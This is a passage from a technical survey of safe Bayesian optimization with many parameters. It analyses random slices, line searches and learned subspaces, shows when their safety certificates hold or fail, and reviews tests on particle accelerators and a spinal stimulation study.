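None of these methods limits what a trial may do to the machine. To make the search safe, let x₀ be a setting already known to be safe and let the optimizer try only settings x = x₀ + Ay. Suppose that g has norm at most B under the full kernel k. On the slice, g becomes a function of y alone, g(x₀ + Ay), and the full kernel becomes

k_A(y, y′) = k(x₀ + Ay, x₀ + Ay′)

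The norm of g on the slice under k_A is also at most B. To see why, split g into two parts, g = g_S + g_R. The part g_S is built from copies of the kernel centred at settings on the slice, and g_R is orthogonal to all such copies. In an RKHS, the value of a function at x equals its inner product with the copy of the kernel centred at x. So g_R is zero everywhere on the slice, and g_S equals g there. Because the two parts are orthogonal,

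‖g_S‖² = ‖g‖² − ‖g_R‖² ≤ B²

If g_S is a finite weighted sum of kernel functions centered at settings on the slice, its squared norm depends only on the weights and the kernel values between those settings. Because k_A is k evaluated at the same settings, replacing k with k_A doesn't change these values, so the norm on the slice is also ‖g_S‖. Taking limits extends the result to functions that aren't finite sums.

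For example, let g be a single squared-exponential bump of height 3 centred one lengthscale away from the slice. Its norm is 3. Restricted to the slice, g is a bump of height 1.82 with norm 1.82.

The proof does not require g to depend on only a few directions. The safety certificate holds for every setting the optimizer tries, even if the slice is a poor one and g depends on all 100 parameters with interactions of every order. With the kernel k_A, the GP's mean and standard deviation at those settings are the same as the full model's, because the kernel values between the settings are the same. The slice therefore restricts only the search. By comparison, *Semi-supervised Embedding Learning for High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reports that HeSBO's analysis shows the GP's mean and variance do not change much under certain conditions.

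The kernel k_A also needs no further fitting once the full kernel k has been fitted. If k is squared-exponential with lengthscale ℓ, then k_A has the form that Letham and colleagues derived, with Γ = AᵀA/(2ℓ²). If the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors, k_A is the d-dimensional squared-exponential kernel with the same lengthscale.

The bound B may be easier to justify on a slice. Under the earlier product of ten Matérn kernels, a function of one gain with norm 1 had a norm of about 6,600 over all ten gains, but its norm is only 2.7 on a slice that moves that gain and one other. The guarantee only requires B to bound the norm of g on the slice, so a far smaller value may be enough. However, inheritance only proves that a B that is correct for the whole space is correct for every slice, so choosing a smaller one is a separate assumption that needs its own justification.

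The same GP, defined over all D parameters, can model several slices at once using every measurement, as the GP of Kirschner and colleagues does for lines. REMBO's independent slices cannot share data because each has its own latent variables. The GP can also model a slice that grows, as in BAxUS. The confidence width should then use the information gain of the full kernel, or of a slice fixed in advance that contains all the others.

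Restricting the search to a slice greatly reduces the number of trials needed. For example, 20 parameters might each range over 14 lengthscales, with the seed in the middle and ten parameters tied to each of two latent variables. Moving ten parameters together covers √10 times the distance of moving one, so the slice is a square about 44 lengthscales on a side. Putting every setting in this square within one lengthscale of a measurement takes at least 624 trials, compared with more than 10²⁴ in the full box. A real two-parameter problem would need only 63. The slice needs about ten times as many because the safety model does not assume that most parameters are irrelevant.

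### How to lose the guarantee

Putting an arbitrary kernel on y can easily invalidate the safety guarantee. With 100 parameters and standard normal entries in A, a step of 0.5 in y moves x by about 5. If the full squared-exponential kernel has a lengthscale of 1, the correlation between the two settings is about 0.000004. An engineer who gives y a lengthscale of 1 because it looks natural assumes a correlation of 0.88. Fitting the lengthscale to the data doesn't make the lengthscale reliable. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, warns that safety depends heavily on such constants and mentions violations caused by wrong values.

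A lengthscale that is too short is much safer than one that is too long. A lemma that Hutter and colleagues adapt for their regret proof limits how much the norm can grow when the lengthscale shrinks. Halving the lengthscale on a four-dimensional slice multiplies the norm by at most 4, so the engineer can compensate by making B four times as large. If the lengthscale is too long, no such factor exists, and the norm may be infinite.

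Clipping breaks the certificate if the kernel uses the unclipped settings. Suppose two parameters must stay between −1 and 1, the seed is (0, 0), the slice is x = (y, 2y), and

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 4x₁ + 2x₂

with a threshold of 0. Up to y = 0.5 the two effects cancel, and every trial returns 1. Beyond that point x₂ stays at its limit while x₁ keeps rising, so g equals 3 − 4y. It crosses the threshold at y = 0.75 and reaches −1 at y = 1. As a function of y, g has a kink at 0.5. Under a squared-exponential kernel, or under the quadrotor's Matérn kernel, a function with a kink has infinite norm, and no value of B covers it.

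REMBO and ALEBO each already contain a remedy. One version of REMBO's kernel measures distances between the clipped settings, so the certificate applies to the setting the machine actually runs. ALEBO's linear limits avoid the problem by excluding every y that would need clipping.

Measurements from earlier work can cause a similar error if they lie off the slice. The full kernel can use them as they are, but a model that contains only y has to project them onto the slice first, which attributes the result to a setting nobody has tried. For example, let g = 1 − 4x₁(1 − x₂), with a threshold of 0, and let the slice contain only settings with x₂ = 0. An earlier trial at (0.5, 1) returned 1. Projected onto the slice, it becomes a measurement of 1 at (0.5, 0), where g is actually −1.

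The certificate also stops applying if the machine leaves the slice, which can happen when an operator adjusts another parameter or a component drifts. If each of 100 parameters drifts by 0.01, the setting moves by a distance of 0.1. With a rate limit of L = 10, as in the earlier SafeOpt example, g could fall by 1. An engineer who expects drift has to require that much extra margin before certifying a setting, or include the drifting parameters in the search. The danger is greater with models that leave out the other directions, because nothing in their output shows that the machine has left the slice.

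### What the slice leaves out

A search within a slice can stay safe and still fail to reach good settings. Suppose that settings of 100 parameters are safe only within a distance w of one long line through the seed, and that good settings lie far along that line. On average, a random two-dimensional slice captures only 2 per cent of the squared length of a vector along the line. In a slice that captures this average share, the optimizer reaches the edge of the safe region after about 1.01w, even along the most favourable direction.

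Slicing can also cut a connected safe region into pieces. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of a U-shaped safe region in two dimensions. SafeOpt can follow the U from one arm to the other, but a line that crosses both arms has an unsafe gap between them. This cannot happen if the safe region is convex, because the straight path between any two safe settings on the slice is then safe and lies on the slice.

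### Counting the directions of both functions

REMBO's condition, that d is at least the effective dimension of f, is not enough to find a good safe setting. Suppose f depends only on x₁ and is best at x₁ = 1, and that a setting is safe if x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5. A random line through the seed, at zero, almost always contains a setting with x₁ = 1, but x₂ at that setting is the ratio of two independent normal variables, so it is within the safe range only 30 per cent of the time.

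With two latent variables the optimizer can set x₁ and x₂ independently, and the difficulty disappears if one ignores the box limits. The general argument extends the proof for REMBO. Let f have effective dimension d_f and g have effective dimension d_g, and let Φ now contain perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of both. Call the number of these vectors m. It is at most d_f + d_g, and smaller if f and g share directions. For the best safe setting x*, the optimizer needs a y that solves

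ΦᵀAy = Φᵀ(x* − x₀)

This gives m equations in d unknowns, which have a solution with probability one if d is at least m. At x₀ + Ay, f and g have the same values as at x*, so the setting is equally good and also safe. Therefore d = d_f + d_g is always enough.

Each additional safety function adds its own directions. If a machine's score and three safety limits each depend on two directions of their own, the slice may need eight dimensions, which saves nothing on a controller with six gains. If f and g are the same function, as in the first quadrotor experiment, the slice needs only as many dimensions as the effective dimension of f.

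If g depends on more directions than the engineer expected, the slice may not contain a good safe setting, and the optimizer ends up with a worse result. The full kernel does not require g to have a low effective dimension, so this error doesn't lead the optimizer to certify an unsafe setting, as it could with a low-dimensional model of g.

An equally good safe setting can exist without a safe path to it. The equations match the values of f and g at two settings but not at the settings in between. If an unsafe region separates x* from the seed in the full space, a safe search cannot reach the matching point on the slice either.

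Without box limits, a slice with at least d_g dimensions does not create new gaps. The optimizer can move independently along each direction that affects g, so for any safe path through the full space, the slice contains a path along which g takes the same values. This result does not apply to the U-shaped region because g depends on two directions there and the line has only one dimension. With box limits, following the matching path may require moving an irrelevant parameter past its limit, so the slice can lose the only safe way around an obstacle.

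Even if a path exists, it may be too long to follow. Under the full kernel, each certificate reaches only a certain distance in x, whether or not the movement affects g. For any particular direction that matters, the best step within a four-dimensional slice of a 100-dimensional space typically makes about a fifth of the progress of a direct step, so the optimizer needs about five times as many steps. Increasing the number of latent variables, d, shortens the path but enlarges the region to search, so choosing d is a compromise even when the effective dimensions are known.

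### Few experiments so far

Published tests of safe optimization in random slices are scarce. No study seems to have run a SafeOpt-type method on a random slice of several dimensions, used the inherited kernel and counted the violations. Kirschner and colleagues compared their line searches with REMBO only on problems without safety limits, though they mention that their method could also use slices with more dimensions. Letham and colleagues included constraints in some tests of ALEBO, such as a limit on the training time of neural networks. But they scored each method by the best permissible setting it found, so impermissible trials took up time but were not otherwise penalized.

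Other methods reduce the search over many parameters in different ways. *Opening the Black Box* proposes SafeOpt-HD, which uses a fast simulator that may be inaccurate to find the promising parts of the domain before the real trials begin. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* introduces a method that replaces the norm bound with a known limit on how fast the function can change. This method works without a grid in a moderate number of dimensions.

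The nearest published test is *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* by Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024). Their method, HdSafeBO, searches a low-dimensional space derived from data rather than drawn at random. It finds this space with either principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which the data vary most, or a neural network trained to compress settings and reconstruct them. Wei and colleagues prove that a safety probability on the compressed space also holds in the original space if the kernel depends only on the difference between settings and the compression preserves distances. For kernels that depend only on distance, this is a special case of the inherited kernel, since equal distances give equal kernel values. The kernel k_A needs no such condition because it measures distances in the original space.

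HdSafeBO also gives a weaker safety guarantee than SafeOpt. It is designed to keep each trial safe with a chosen probability, rather than the whole run safe with high probability. For a chosen probability of 90 per cent, it lowers the prediction by 1.28 standard deviations, and for one below 50 per cent, it raises the prediction. Wei and colleagues argue that this optimism is practical when prior knowledge has already excluded most dangerous settings.

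HdSafeBO was tested with 50 principal components on random functions of 1,000 parameters with an effective dimension of 40. SafeOpt could not expand beyond its initial points. HdSafeBO found better settings than five other methods, and 81 per cent of its samples were safe, against 77 or 78 per cent for the others. Nearly one sample in five was still unsafe, so the test is stronger evidence of better optimization than of safety. The initial data may have contributed to the unsafe samples, because HdSafeBO compresses the initial measurements along with the later ones, and 200 initial settings in 1,000 dimensions will generally not all fit on a 50-dimensional slice.

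The results on a paraplegic patient were better. HdSafeBO used 16 latent variables to choose stimulation patterns for an electrode array implanted at the spine. It started with 132 configurations based on clinical experience, then ran 504 trials over a month, in which three patterns counted as unsafe. These caused large leg movements but no pain or injury, and control improved for seven of eight target muscles. However, clinical knowledge had already restricted the parameters, and Wei and colleagues warn that the method may choose more unsafe settings on a completely unexplored problem. They also recommend checking how well the compression preserves distances before the first trial, because imperfect compression can lead to unsafe behaviour.

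## Searching one line at a time

An engineer who searches one random slice has to hope that it contains good safe settings. Kirschner and colleagues search a sequence of slices instead, each a single line through the best setting found so far. They call the method LineBO, or SafeLineBO when it uses SafeOpt to search each line. SafeLineBO repeats four steps:

1. Fit one GP to f and one to g over all D parameters, using every measurement so far.
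2. Choose a direction and take the line through the current best setting in that direction.
3. Run SafeOpt on this line until the error in the best value found there is below a chosen accuracy ε.
4. Move to the best setting on the line and go back to step 2.

On a line, the settings that SafeOpt can reach from its starting point form an interval, so only the two ends can be expanders. A few hundred candidates cover the line finely enough. Measurements from earlier lines improve predictions on a new line wherever the lines pass close together, which happens more often as the search approaches an optimum.

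### Choosing the direction

The simplest rule picks a direction uniformly at random. It needs no extra trials or knowledge of f, but searching along most random directions in a large space makes little progress. On average, the squared slope of f along a random line is 1/D of its squared slope in the steepest direction. With 40 parameters, the typical slope is therefore about 16 per cent of the steepest one.

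Coordinate search changes one parameter at a time. It did well on several of the standard test functions, which Kirschner and colleagues attribute partly to symmetries in those functions. It is less suitable when parameters have to change together. *Automation of accelerator tuning with safety constraints using Bayesian Optimisation* (Snuverink, 2022) describes a session on a muon beamline with 20 coupled settings and no safety limit. Coordinate search made slow, noisy progress, while a search along estimated directions of ascent improved steadily and was still making small gains after an hour. One session is weak evidence, and Snuverink notes that the noise settings may have been wrong during the coordinate search.

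The third rule estimates the direction in which f improves fastest. The optimizer draws a random function from the GP's posterior, takes a small step from the current best setting along that function's gradient, and measures there. After 2D of these measurements, it searches along the gradient of the posterior mean. This rule worked best on a ten-parameter Gaussian peak, where noise almost hid the slope at the starting point.

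The probes weaken the safety guarantee because they lie off the line that SafeOpt searches, and the published procedure does not check them against the lower bound on g. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) fixed this in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* by choosing the probes only from certified settings in a small ball around the current best setting. The next line runs from the old best setting through the best certified setting in the ball.

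### How fast the lines approach an optimum

Kirschner and colleagues prove two convergence results for random directions, both without safety limits. The first concerns the best setting anywhere. If f has effective dimension d_e, then after K lines the gap to the optimum is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

(ln(1/δ) / K)^(2/(d_e − 1)) + ε

The theorem assumes that f has bounded norm under a twice-differentiable kernel and that its slope is zero at the optimum. Near such an optimum, f falls off no faster than a quadratic. In the d_e dimensions that affect f, the settings whose values are within τ of the best therefore include a ball with a radius proportional to √τ. A random line through the current best setting hits this ball with probability proportional to the radius raised to the power d_e − 1. In three dimensions, for example, the share of directions that hit the ball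 grows as the square of its radius. The chance per line is thus of order τ^((d_e − 1)/2), and solving for the τ that K lines are likely to reach gives the rate.

Irrelevant parameters do not affect whether a line passes through the ball, so the optimizer, unlike REMBO, adapts to the effective dimension d_e without being given its value. Box limits weaken this advantage because a line may leave the box before it reaches the ball.

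The table shows the first term of the bound for two effective dimensions, leaving out constants and the factor ln(1/δ). It assumes ten trials per line.

| Lines | Trials | Gap for d_e = 3 | Gap for d_e = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Adapting to the effective dimension helps only if that dimension is small. For d_e = 3, the exponent is 1, so ten times as many lines reduce the gap tenfold. For d_e = 11, the exponent is 0.2, and the same reduction takes 100,000 times as many lines.

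The second result is more favourable but applies only near an optimum. Suppose every line search stays in a region where f is a smooth peak that curves downwards by at least a and at most b in every direction. Each line then reduces the remaining gap by at least a fraction a/(bD) on average, apart from an error that adds up to at most εbD/a. For a round peak with ten parameters, this fraction is 10 per cent, so 22 lines reduce the gap tenfold. If the peak is ten times as sharply curved in one direction as in another, the same reduction takes 230 lines.

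For a squared-exponential kernel, this gives a bound on the gap that scales as D^(3/2) √(ln T / T) after T trials. The bound is polynomial in D, but going from 10 parameters to 40 still requires about 64 times as many trials for the same bound.

As stated, the local theorem excludes functions with irrelevant parameters, because f has no curvature in those directions and a is zero. But the proof is easy to extend when there are no box limits. Searching a random line in the full space then changes f in the same way as searching a random line through the relevant directions alone, so the argument holds with d_e in place of D.

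### Safe on every line, but not always able to get across

Safety requires only that the full-space model of g is valid. The confidence bound then holds at every setting and in every round simultaneously, so the optimizer can choose its lines by any rule, including one that depends on the data. A bound B that is correct for the full space is also correct on every line, as it is on any slice.

Reaching the best safe setting requires much more. Suppose the U-shaped safe region mentioned earlier is three units wide and three high, with arms and base one unit thick. The seed is at the top of the left arm. The objective f rises steeply with height and slightly from left to right, so the best setting is at the top of the right arm. SafeOpt expands down the left arm, along the base and up the right arm, because it runs expanders even where f is low.

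SafeLineBO can search straight down the left arm too, but it then moves to the best setting on that line, which is back at the top. Every straight path from there to the right arm crosses the unsafe gap. Three lines could go round the U, but the first two would have to end at worse settings than the starting one.

A line search can also get stuck in a convex safe region, which has no such gaps. Let f = 2x₁ + x₂, let both parameters be at least 0, and let a setting be safe if x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. From the seed (0, 0), a coordinate search that starts with x₁ goes straight to the optimum at (1, 0), where f is 2. If it starts with x₂, it stops at (0, 1), where f is 1. Raising x₁ from there would break the limit, and lowering x₂ alone would reduce f. The direction of steepest ascent also leads out of the safe region. A random line through (0, 1) has about a one in ten chance of containing a safe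 point with a higher f.

The 2022 version handles this case better than the original descent rule because it searches toward the best certified setting nearby. Near the limit, that direction can run along the boundary instead of into it.

The example also shows why the global rate doesn't carry over to safe optimization. The theorem assumes that f has zero slope at the best setting, but the best safe setting often lies at the safety limit, where f still has a slope. Kirschner and colleagues do not claim a rate under safety constraints, but they expect the search to succeed if, for instance, all settings better than the starting point are safe and form a convex set.

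### Synthetic tests and the free electron laser

The synthetic tests used the same three functions as the tests of SafeCtrlBO. Each test ran 100 times with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, and the safe versions started from random points. The line methods found clearly better settings than SafeOpt on Camelback and than SafeOpt with swarms on the larger functions. However, the safety limit applied to the objective itself, so a better setting was always a safer one. This made the problem much easier than one where performance and safety conflict.

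The same is true of the tests on SwissFEL, a free electron laser in Switzerland that turns accelerated electrons into short X-ray pulses. The aim was to maximize the pulse energy, and the only safety constraint was a lower limit on that energy, which experiments running at the same time need. Limiting the number of electrons that escape from the beam would have been a more serious test, but technical problems made the monitors that detect them unavailable.

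Machine experts chose 5 to 40 parameters to tune. Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues report in *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL* that the full set consisted of 24 target values for the beam's position, five focusing magnets and 11 gap widths in the undulators, the magnet arrays where the electrons emit X-rays. Each trial averaged ten measurements of the pulse energy.

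The team detuned the machine and ran LineBO and Nelder–Mead, a standard search method without a statistical model, twice each from the same starting point. LineBO improved faster and reached higher energies both times. After about 600 trials, or 15 minutes, it had beaten the setting operators had found with the help of a random search. In a separate comparison with 24 parameters, SafeLineBO kept the energy above the limit, while LineBO without the constraint repeatedly let it fall below. SafeLineBO also found better settings, probably because it wasted no trials on settings with very low energy.

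The evidence for 40 parameters is a single run, which reached good values after 800 trials. All the SwissFEL line searches used the descent rule, which doesn't check its probes, so the safe run supports the method in practice but doesn't test the safety theorem.

### The proton accelerator

The 2022 study tested safety under harder conditions, tuning magnets at the High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA), whose beam carries about 1.3 megawatts. Protons that stray from the beam can damage the machine, so a protection system shuts the beam off when any of its signals crosses a limit. The objective was to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. The optimizer had to keep 224 signals below their limits, or below lower warning levels where these existed.

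For the first comparison, the team reduced the beam's intensity and detuned five magnets. Nelder–Mead caused a shutdown on its 12th trial, and a line search without safety constraints caused one on its 19th. The safe line searches caused no shutdowns and reduced the losses to about the same level as CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that crossed a warning threshold during its search.

At full intensity with 16 magnets, the safe coordinate search caused a shutdown, and its run ended after 110 trials. CMA-ES also caused a shutdown, and its run ended after 50 trials. The safe ascent search completed two runs without a shutdown.

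These runs used an earlier configuration that had no safety margin and modeled the largest of the 224 normalized signals with a single GP. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that this combined signal was not smooth enough for the model, although noise in a signal close to its limit could also explain the shutdown. The largest of several smooth functions usually has a kink where one overtakes another, and, as in the earlier clipping example, no bound B holds for a function with a kink. Searching along a line does not solve this, because the function still has a kink wherever the line crosses it.

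The team avoided the kinks in the five-magnet comparison by modelling every signal separately. The number of limits alone is not a serious problem for the theory, since with the values used earlier, making the guarantee hold for all 224 signals at once raises the confidence width only from 9.2 to 9.9.

In practice, the team used a width of 1. If the model is correct, a setting whose bound just meets the limit has a 16 per cent chance of breaking it. To compensate, the later configuration required predictions to stay 10 per cent below each limit and allowed steps of at most 10 per cent of a parameter range. With their kernel, a precise measurement of a signal at half its limit is enough to certify settings up to 6 per cent of the range away. At a width of 9.2, that distance would fall to 0.7 per cent of the range. The short steps also saved time because the accelerator's feedback systems settled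 faster. Searches without a step limit took about one and a half times as long.

Searching along lines also makes it easy for people to supervise the optimizer. The software plots each safety prediction along the current line, so operators can see whether the certified interval looks plausible. The plots can reveal a lengthscale that is too long. Kirschner and colleagues recommend shortening it if trials come close to the limit or the curve looks smoother than the data.

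Another test at SwissFEL included a constraint on electron losses, combining 16 monitors into one signal. The team observed no losses during the run, so the test shows little about how the method behaves near a limit.

### A budget of a hundred trials

Hundreds of trials are practical at SwissFEL because each takes about half a second. At HIPA, a trial takes about five seconds, according to Snuverink. On a machine that needs five minutes per trial, the 800 trials of the 40-parameter run would take 67 hours.

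With D parameters, the 2022 version spends 2D trials on finding a direction and ten on searching the line. A budget of 100 trials covers four complete rounds with six parameters, two with 16 and only one with 40. Coordinate search needs no trials to find a direction, but at ten trials per line, the same budget lets it adjust each of ten parameters just once. This fits the results of the motor test described earlier, where the line methods improved the score only slightly in 100 trials. With so few trials, a line search can improve a decent starting point, but there is little reason to expect it to find the best safe setting.

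Computing with a full-space GP takes longer as measurements accumulate, which soon becomes a problem on machines with fast trials. Kirschner and colleagues put the practical limit at about 1,000 to 2,000 measurements. De Blasi and colleagues, who addressed safe search with many parameters in *Multi-pronged Safe Bayesian Optimization for High Dimensions* (2021), later worked on this problem for machines that keep learning during production. In *Safe contextual Bayesian optimization integrated in industrial control for self-learning machines* (2023), De Blasi, Bahrami and colleagues accept that subspace methods can solve problems with many parameters safely, but consider the growing dataset an obstacle to running them continuously. Their optimizer, which they used on a machine that straightens saw blades, discards the less informative measurements and predicts from nearby data.

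## Subspaces learned from data

Searching along a random direction usually makes little progress, and the best line searches already use measurements to choose better directions. Other methods estimate a few important directions from data and ignore the rest. This can affect safety because these methods often use the estimated directions to model g as well as to search.

### Averaging the gradient

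An active subspace consists of the few directions in which a function changes most on average. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, find it from gradients. Let ∇g(x) be the column of the D slopes of g at setting x. Multiplying this column by its own transpose gives a D × D matrix, and averaging that matrix over the settings gives

C = E[∇g(x) ∇g(x)ᵀ]

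The engineer chooses the probability density for the average, such as a uniform density over the parameter ranges. The eigenvectors of C are D perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ equals the mean squared slope of g along its eigenvector. The method keeps the n eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix W₁ and models g as a function of the n coordinates y = W₁ᵀx.

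For example, exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) depends on both parameters, so a method that drops single parameters cannot simplify it. But its gradient always points along (0.7, 0.3), and the function is constant along (−0.3, 0.7), so one eigenvalue is zero. A single gradient measured at any point gives the direction that matters.

Most functions need more gradients than that. Constantine and his co-authors note that at least D are needed if nothing is known about C in advance. On a machine that returns only the value of g, each gradient takes D + 1 trials, so 20 gradients of a 20-parameter function take 420 trials. Binois and Wycoff consider this generally too many and suggest estimating C from a GP.

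The best prediction that uses only y is F, the average of g over all settings with the same y. Its error satisfies

E[(g − F)²] ≤ C₁ (λₙ₊₁ + … + λ_D)

where C₁ depends only on the domain and the density. The proof fixes y, so that g can vary only along the discarded directions. It then applies Poincaré's inequality, which limits the variance of a function to a constant times its mean squared slope. If the discarded eigenvalues are all zero, g is constant along those directions and the reduced model is exact.

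### Why a mean-square bound does not give safety

A small mean-square error is enough for many engineering purposes, such as estimating how a product's performance varies with its dimensions. A safe optimizer needs the prediction to hold at every setting it certifies, including rare ones. Let six parameters range from 0 to 1, with a safety threshold of 0 and

g(x) = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 2 ∏ᵢ₌₂⁶ max(0, 5xᵢ − 4)

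The product is zero unless x₂ to x₆ all exceed 0.8, as they do in one setting in 3,125. Where all five equal 1, the product lowers g by 2 and makes the setting unsafe. Under uniform sampling, the mean squared slope is 0.25 along x₁ and about 0.002 along the other five parameters combined. If the model keeps only x₁, C₁ is 1/π², and the bound limits the root-mean-square error to 0.014. The error at the unsafe corner is 2, about 140 times that limit.

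A worst-case guarantee has to use the steepest slope in the discarded directions instead of the mean squared slope. If g changes by at most M per unit of distance along them, its values at two settings with the same y that are a distance r apart differ by at most Mr. The optimizer could subtract this amount from its lower bound. In the example M is about 22, so with a margin of one the optimizer could certify only settings within 0.045 in the discarded directions. This would preserve the guarantee but remove most of the benefit of discarding those directions.

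### Gradients from the safe side of a cliff

The active subspace also depends on where the gradients come from. Consider a safety function with a cliff near one edge of the unit square:

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 20 max(0, x₂ − 0.9)

The threshold is again 0. Where x₂ is below 0.9, the slopes are −0.5 along x₁ and 0 along x₂. Above 0.9, the slope along x₂ is −20. The unsafe region starts between x₂ = 0.925 and x₂ = 0.95, depending on x₁, and fills about 6 per cent of the square.

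If every gradient comes from settings with x₂ below 0.9, the estimated matrix is

C = [0.25, 0; 0, 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The x₂ direction has an eigenvalue of zero, so the method discards it. The error bound is also zero, and it is correct for the density that produced the gradients, which gives no weight to settings beyond 0.9. But the reduced model predicts 1 − 0.5x₁ for every x₂. It assigns a margin of 1 to the setting (0, 1), where g is actually −1.

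Sampling gradients uniformly from the whole square gives x₂ a mean squared slope of 0.1 × 20² = 40, 160 times that of x₁. The leading eigenvector lies within 1.5 degrees of the x₂ axis, so the method would keep the dangerous direction. However, about six of every 100 sampled settings would be unsafe.

Sampling uniformly from only the safe settings is unreliable even with a complete list of them, and a safe optimizer starts with much less than that. Only 4 per cent of the safe settings lie on the slope above 0.9, so 20 sampled gradients would all miss it 44 per cent of the time. Constantine and colleagues warn more generally that if a function varies only in a small part of its domain, sampled gradients may not reveal the true directions.

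Estimating C from a GP with a full kernel can help if the estimate includes the uncertainty about the slopes. For a squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of one and a lengthscale of 0.05, each slope has a prior variance of 400, so the unexplored strip above 0.9 could raise the estimated mean squared slope along x₂ by as much as 40. However, every other unexplored direction also looks important, so early in a search there may be no directions to discard.

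### The error from a tilted subspace

Suppose g really does depend on only n directions, but the estimated subspace is tilted by an angle θ from the true one. If there are several angles between the subspaces, θ is the largest. Take two settings x and x′ with the same estimated coordinates, a distance r apart. The step between them is perpendicular to the estimated subspace, and the part of it that lies in the true subspace has length at most r sin θ. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

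|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L r sin θ

At a distance of 5 and an angle of 5 degrees, the true values at the two settings can differ by up to 0.44L, although the reduced model predicts the same value for both. An angle of 1 degree still allows a difference of 0.09L at that distance. Such distances are ordinary with many parameters. In a box with 100 parameters between 0 and 1, for example, the centre is exactly 5 from each corner.

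Constantine and his co-authors prove a mean-square version. If ε bounds the error in the matrix of eigenvectors, then

E[(g − F_ε)²] ≤ C₁ (ε √(λ₁ + … + λₙ) + √(λₙ₊₁ + … + λ_D))²

where F_ε is the best prediction from the tilted coordinates. With exact directions, only the discarded eigenvalues matter. With tilted ones, the kept eigenvalues matter too, because part of the variation along the important directions leaks into the discarded coordinates.

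They also recommend adding a noise term to the GP to account for the variation the reduced model leaves out. This term has the same weakness for safety as the noise term in an additive model, because the effect of the discarded coordinates does not average out over repeated trials.

### Estimating the subspace first

In 2013, Djolonga, Krause and Cevher, in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Bandits*, introduced SI-BO, which spends its first trials on finding the subspace and the rest on optimization. It assumes that the function depends on k directions, with k known, and works as follows:

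1. Choose random centres on the unit sphere in the full parameter space.
2. Take small steps from each centre in random directions and measure the changes in the function.
3. Find a matrix of gradients that fits these changes and has the smallest sum of singular values. This favours matrices of low rank, and the gradients of a function with k relevant directions form a matrix of rank at most k.
4. Keep the k leading directions and run GP-UCB on the slice that they span.

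The low-rank assumption removes the need to measure all D slopes separately at each centre. Without noise, the number of trials in the first stage grows as k³D². For two relevant directions among 20 parameters, that is 3,200 trials, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Noise greatly increases the number of trials, because dividing a small change by a small step magnifies the error. The number of repeats grows at least as the inverse square of the step length, so a step of 0.01 requires roughly 10,000 repeats of each measurement.

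Unlike the active-subspace theorem, the analysis of SI-BO includes a worst-case bound. Djolonga and colleagues show that the largest error of the reduced function is at most a constant times the length of the vector of sines of the angles between the true and estimated subspaces. They also show that the function's squared norm on the estimated subspace is at most the original squared norm divided by the product of the cosines of these angles. With two angles of 5 degrees, the norm itself rises by less than half a per cent, and with two angles of 60 degrees, it can double.

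These results suggest how to make the second stage safe. GP-UCB runs only settings on the estimated slice, so a GP fitted to those trials models g at the settings the machine runs. If the engineer can bound the angles, a somewhat larger B covers the effect of the tilt. However, SI-BO also reuses the measurements from its first stage after projecting them onto the slice, which adds an error of up to Lr sin θ to each. A safe version would have to discard these measurements or use a model that keeps their original coordinates.

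The paper appeared at NeurIPS, where a reviewer asked what happens if k is too small. This limits what the search can reach when the kernel is inherited and all trials are on the slice, but projected measurements can make the certificate false.

The first stage is harder to make safe because its centres are spread over the whole sphere. The theory also excludes functions like the cliff, since it assumes curvature at the origin in every relevant direction, and the cliff is flat there along x₂. This assumption matters because, in 100 dimensions, a random unit vector's component in a given two-dimensional subspace typically has a length of only 0.14. The gradients are therefore sampled mostly near the centre of the relevant subspace. Even without a safety rule, the samples would almost never reach a cliff that starts at 0.9.

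### Learning which parameters to ignore

An optimizer can also learn the important directions while it searches. Binois and Wycoff describe a 2014 method by Garnett, Osborne and Hennig that treats the matrix of directions as an unknown part of the kernel. The engineer fixes the number of directions. The method then approximates the probability of each possible matrix given the data and averages its predictions over these matrices. If the data leave a direction uncertain, the error bars widen, which gives some protection against tilt. On the cliff function, however, trials that vary x₂ but keep it below 0.9 would make the method increasingly confident that x₂ has no effect.

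Eriksson and Jankowiak (2021), in *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Sparse Axis-Aligned Subspaces*, look for single parameters to ignore instead of general directions. Their method, SAASBO, uses the kernel

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−½ Σᵢ ρᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

where ρᵢ is the inverse squared lengthscale of parameter i. If ρᵢ is zero, the parameter has no effect. Each ρᵢ has a half-Cauchy prior, which favours values near zero but has a long tail, so clear evidence can still bring a parameter into the model. A shared scale τ controls how strongly the prior favours small values. At its median prior value of 0.1, the probability that ρᵢ exceeds 1 is 6 per cent. For ρᵢ above 100, a lengthscale shorter than 0.1, it is only 0.06 per cent.

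SAASBO draws many plausible sets of lengthscales and averages its rule for choosing the next trial over them. On a 100-parameter problem where only two parameters mattered, it identified those two after about 20 to 30 trials. On a vehicle design problem with 124 parameters, the number of parameters with a clear effect in the model rose from about two to ten as data accumulated. SAASBO also did well on functions that Eriksson and Jankowiak had rotated at random, so that no single parameter matched an important direction.

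None of these results tests safety. The vehicle had 68 performance constraints, but Eriksson and Jankowiak turned them into a penalty on the objective, so violating a constraint only lowered the score.

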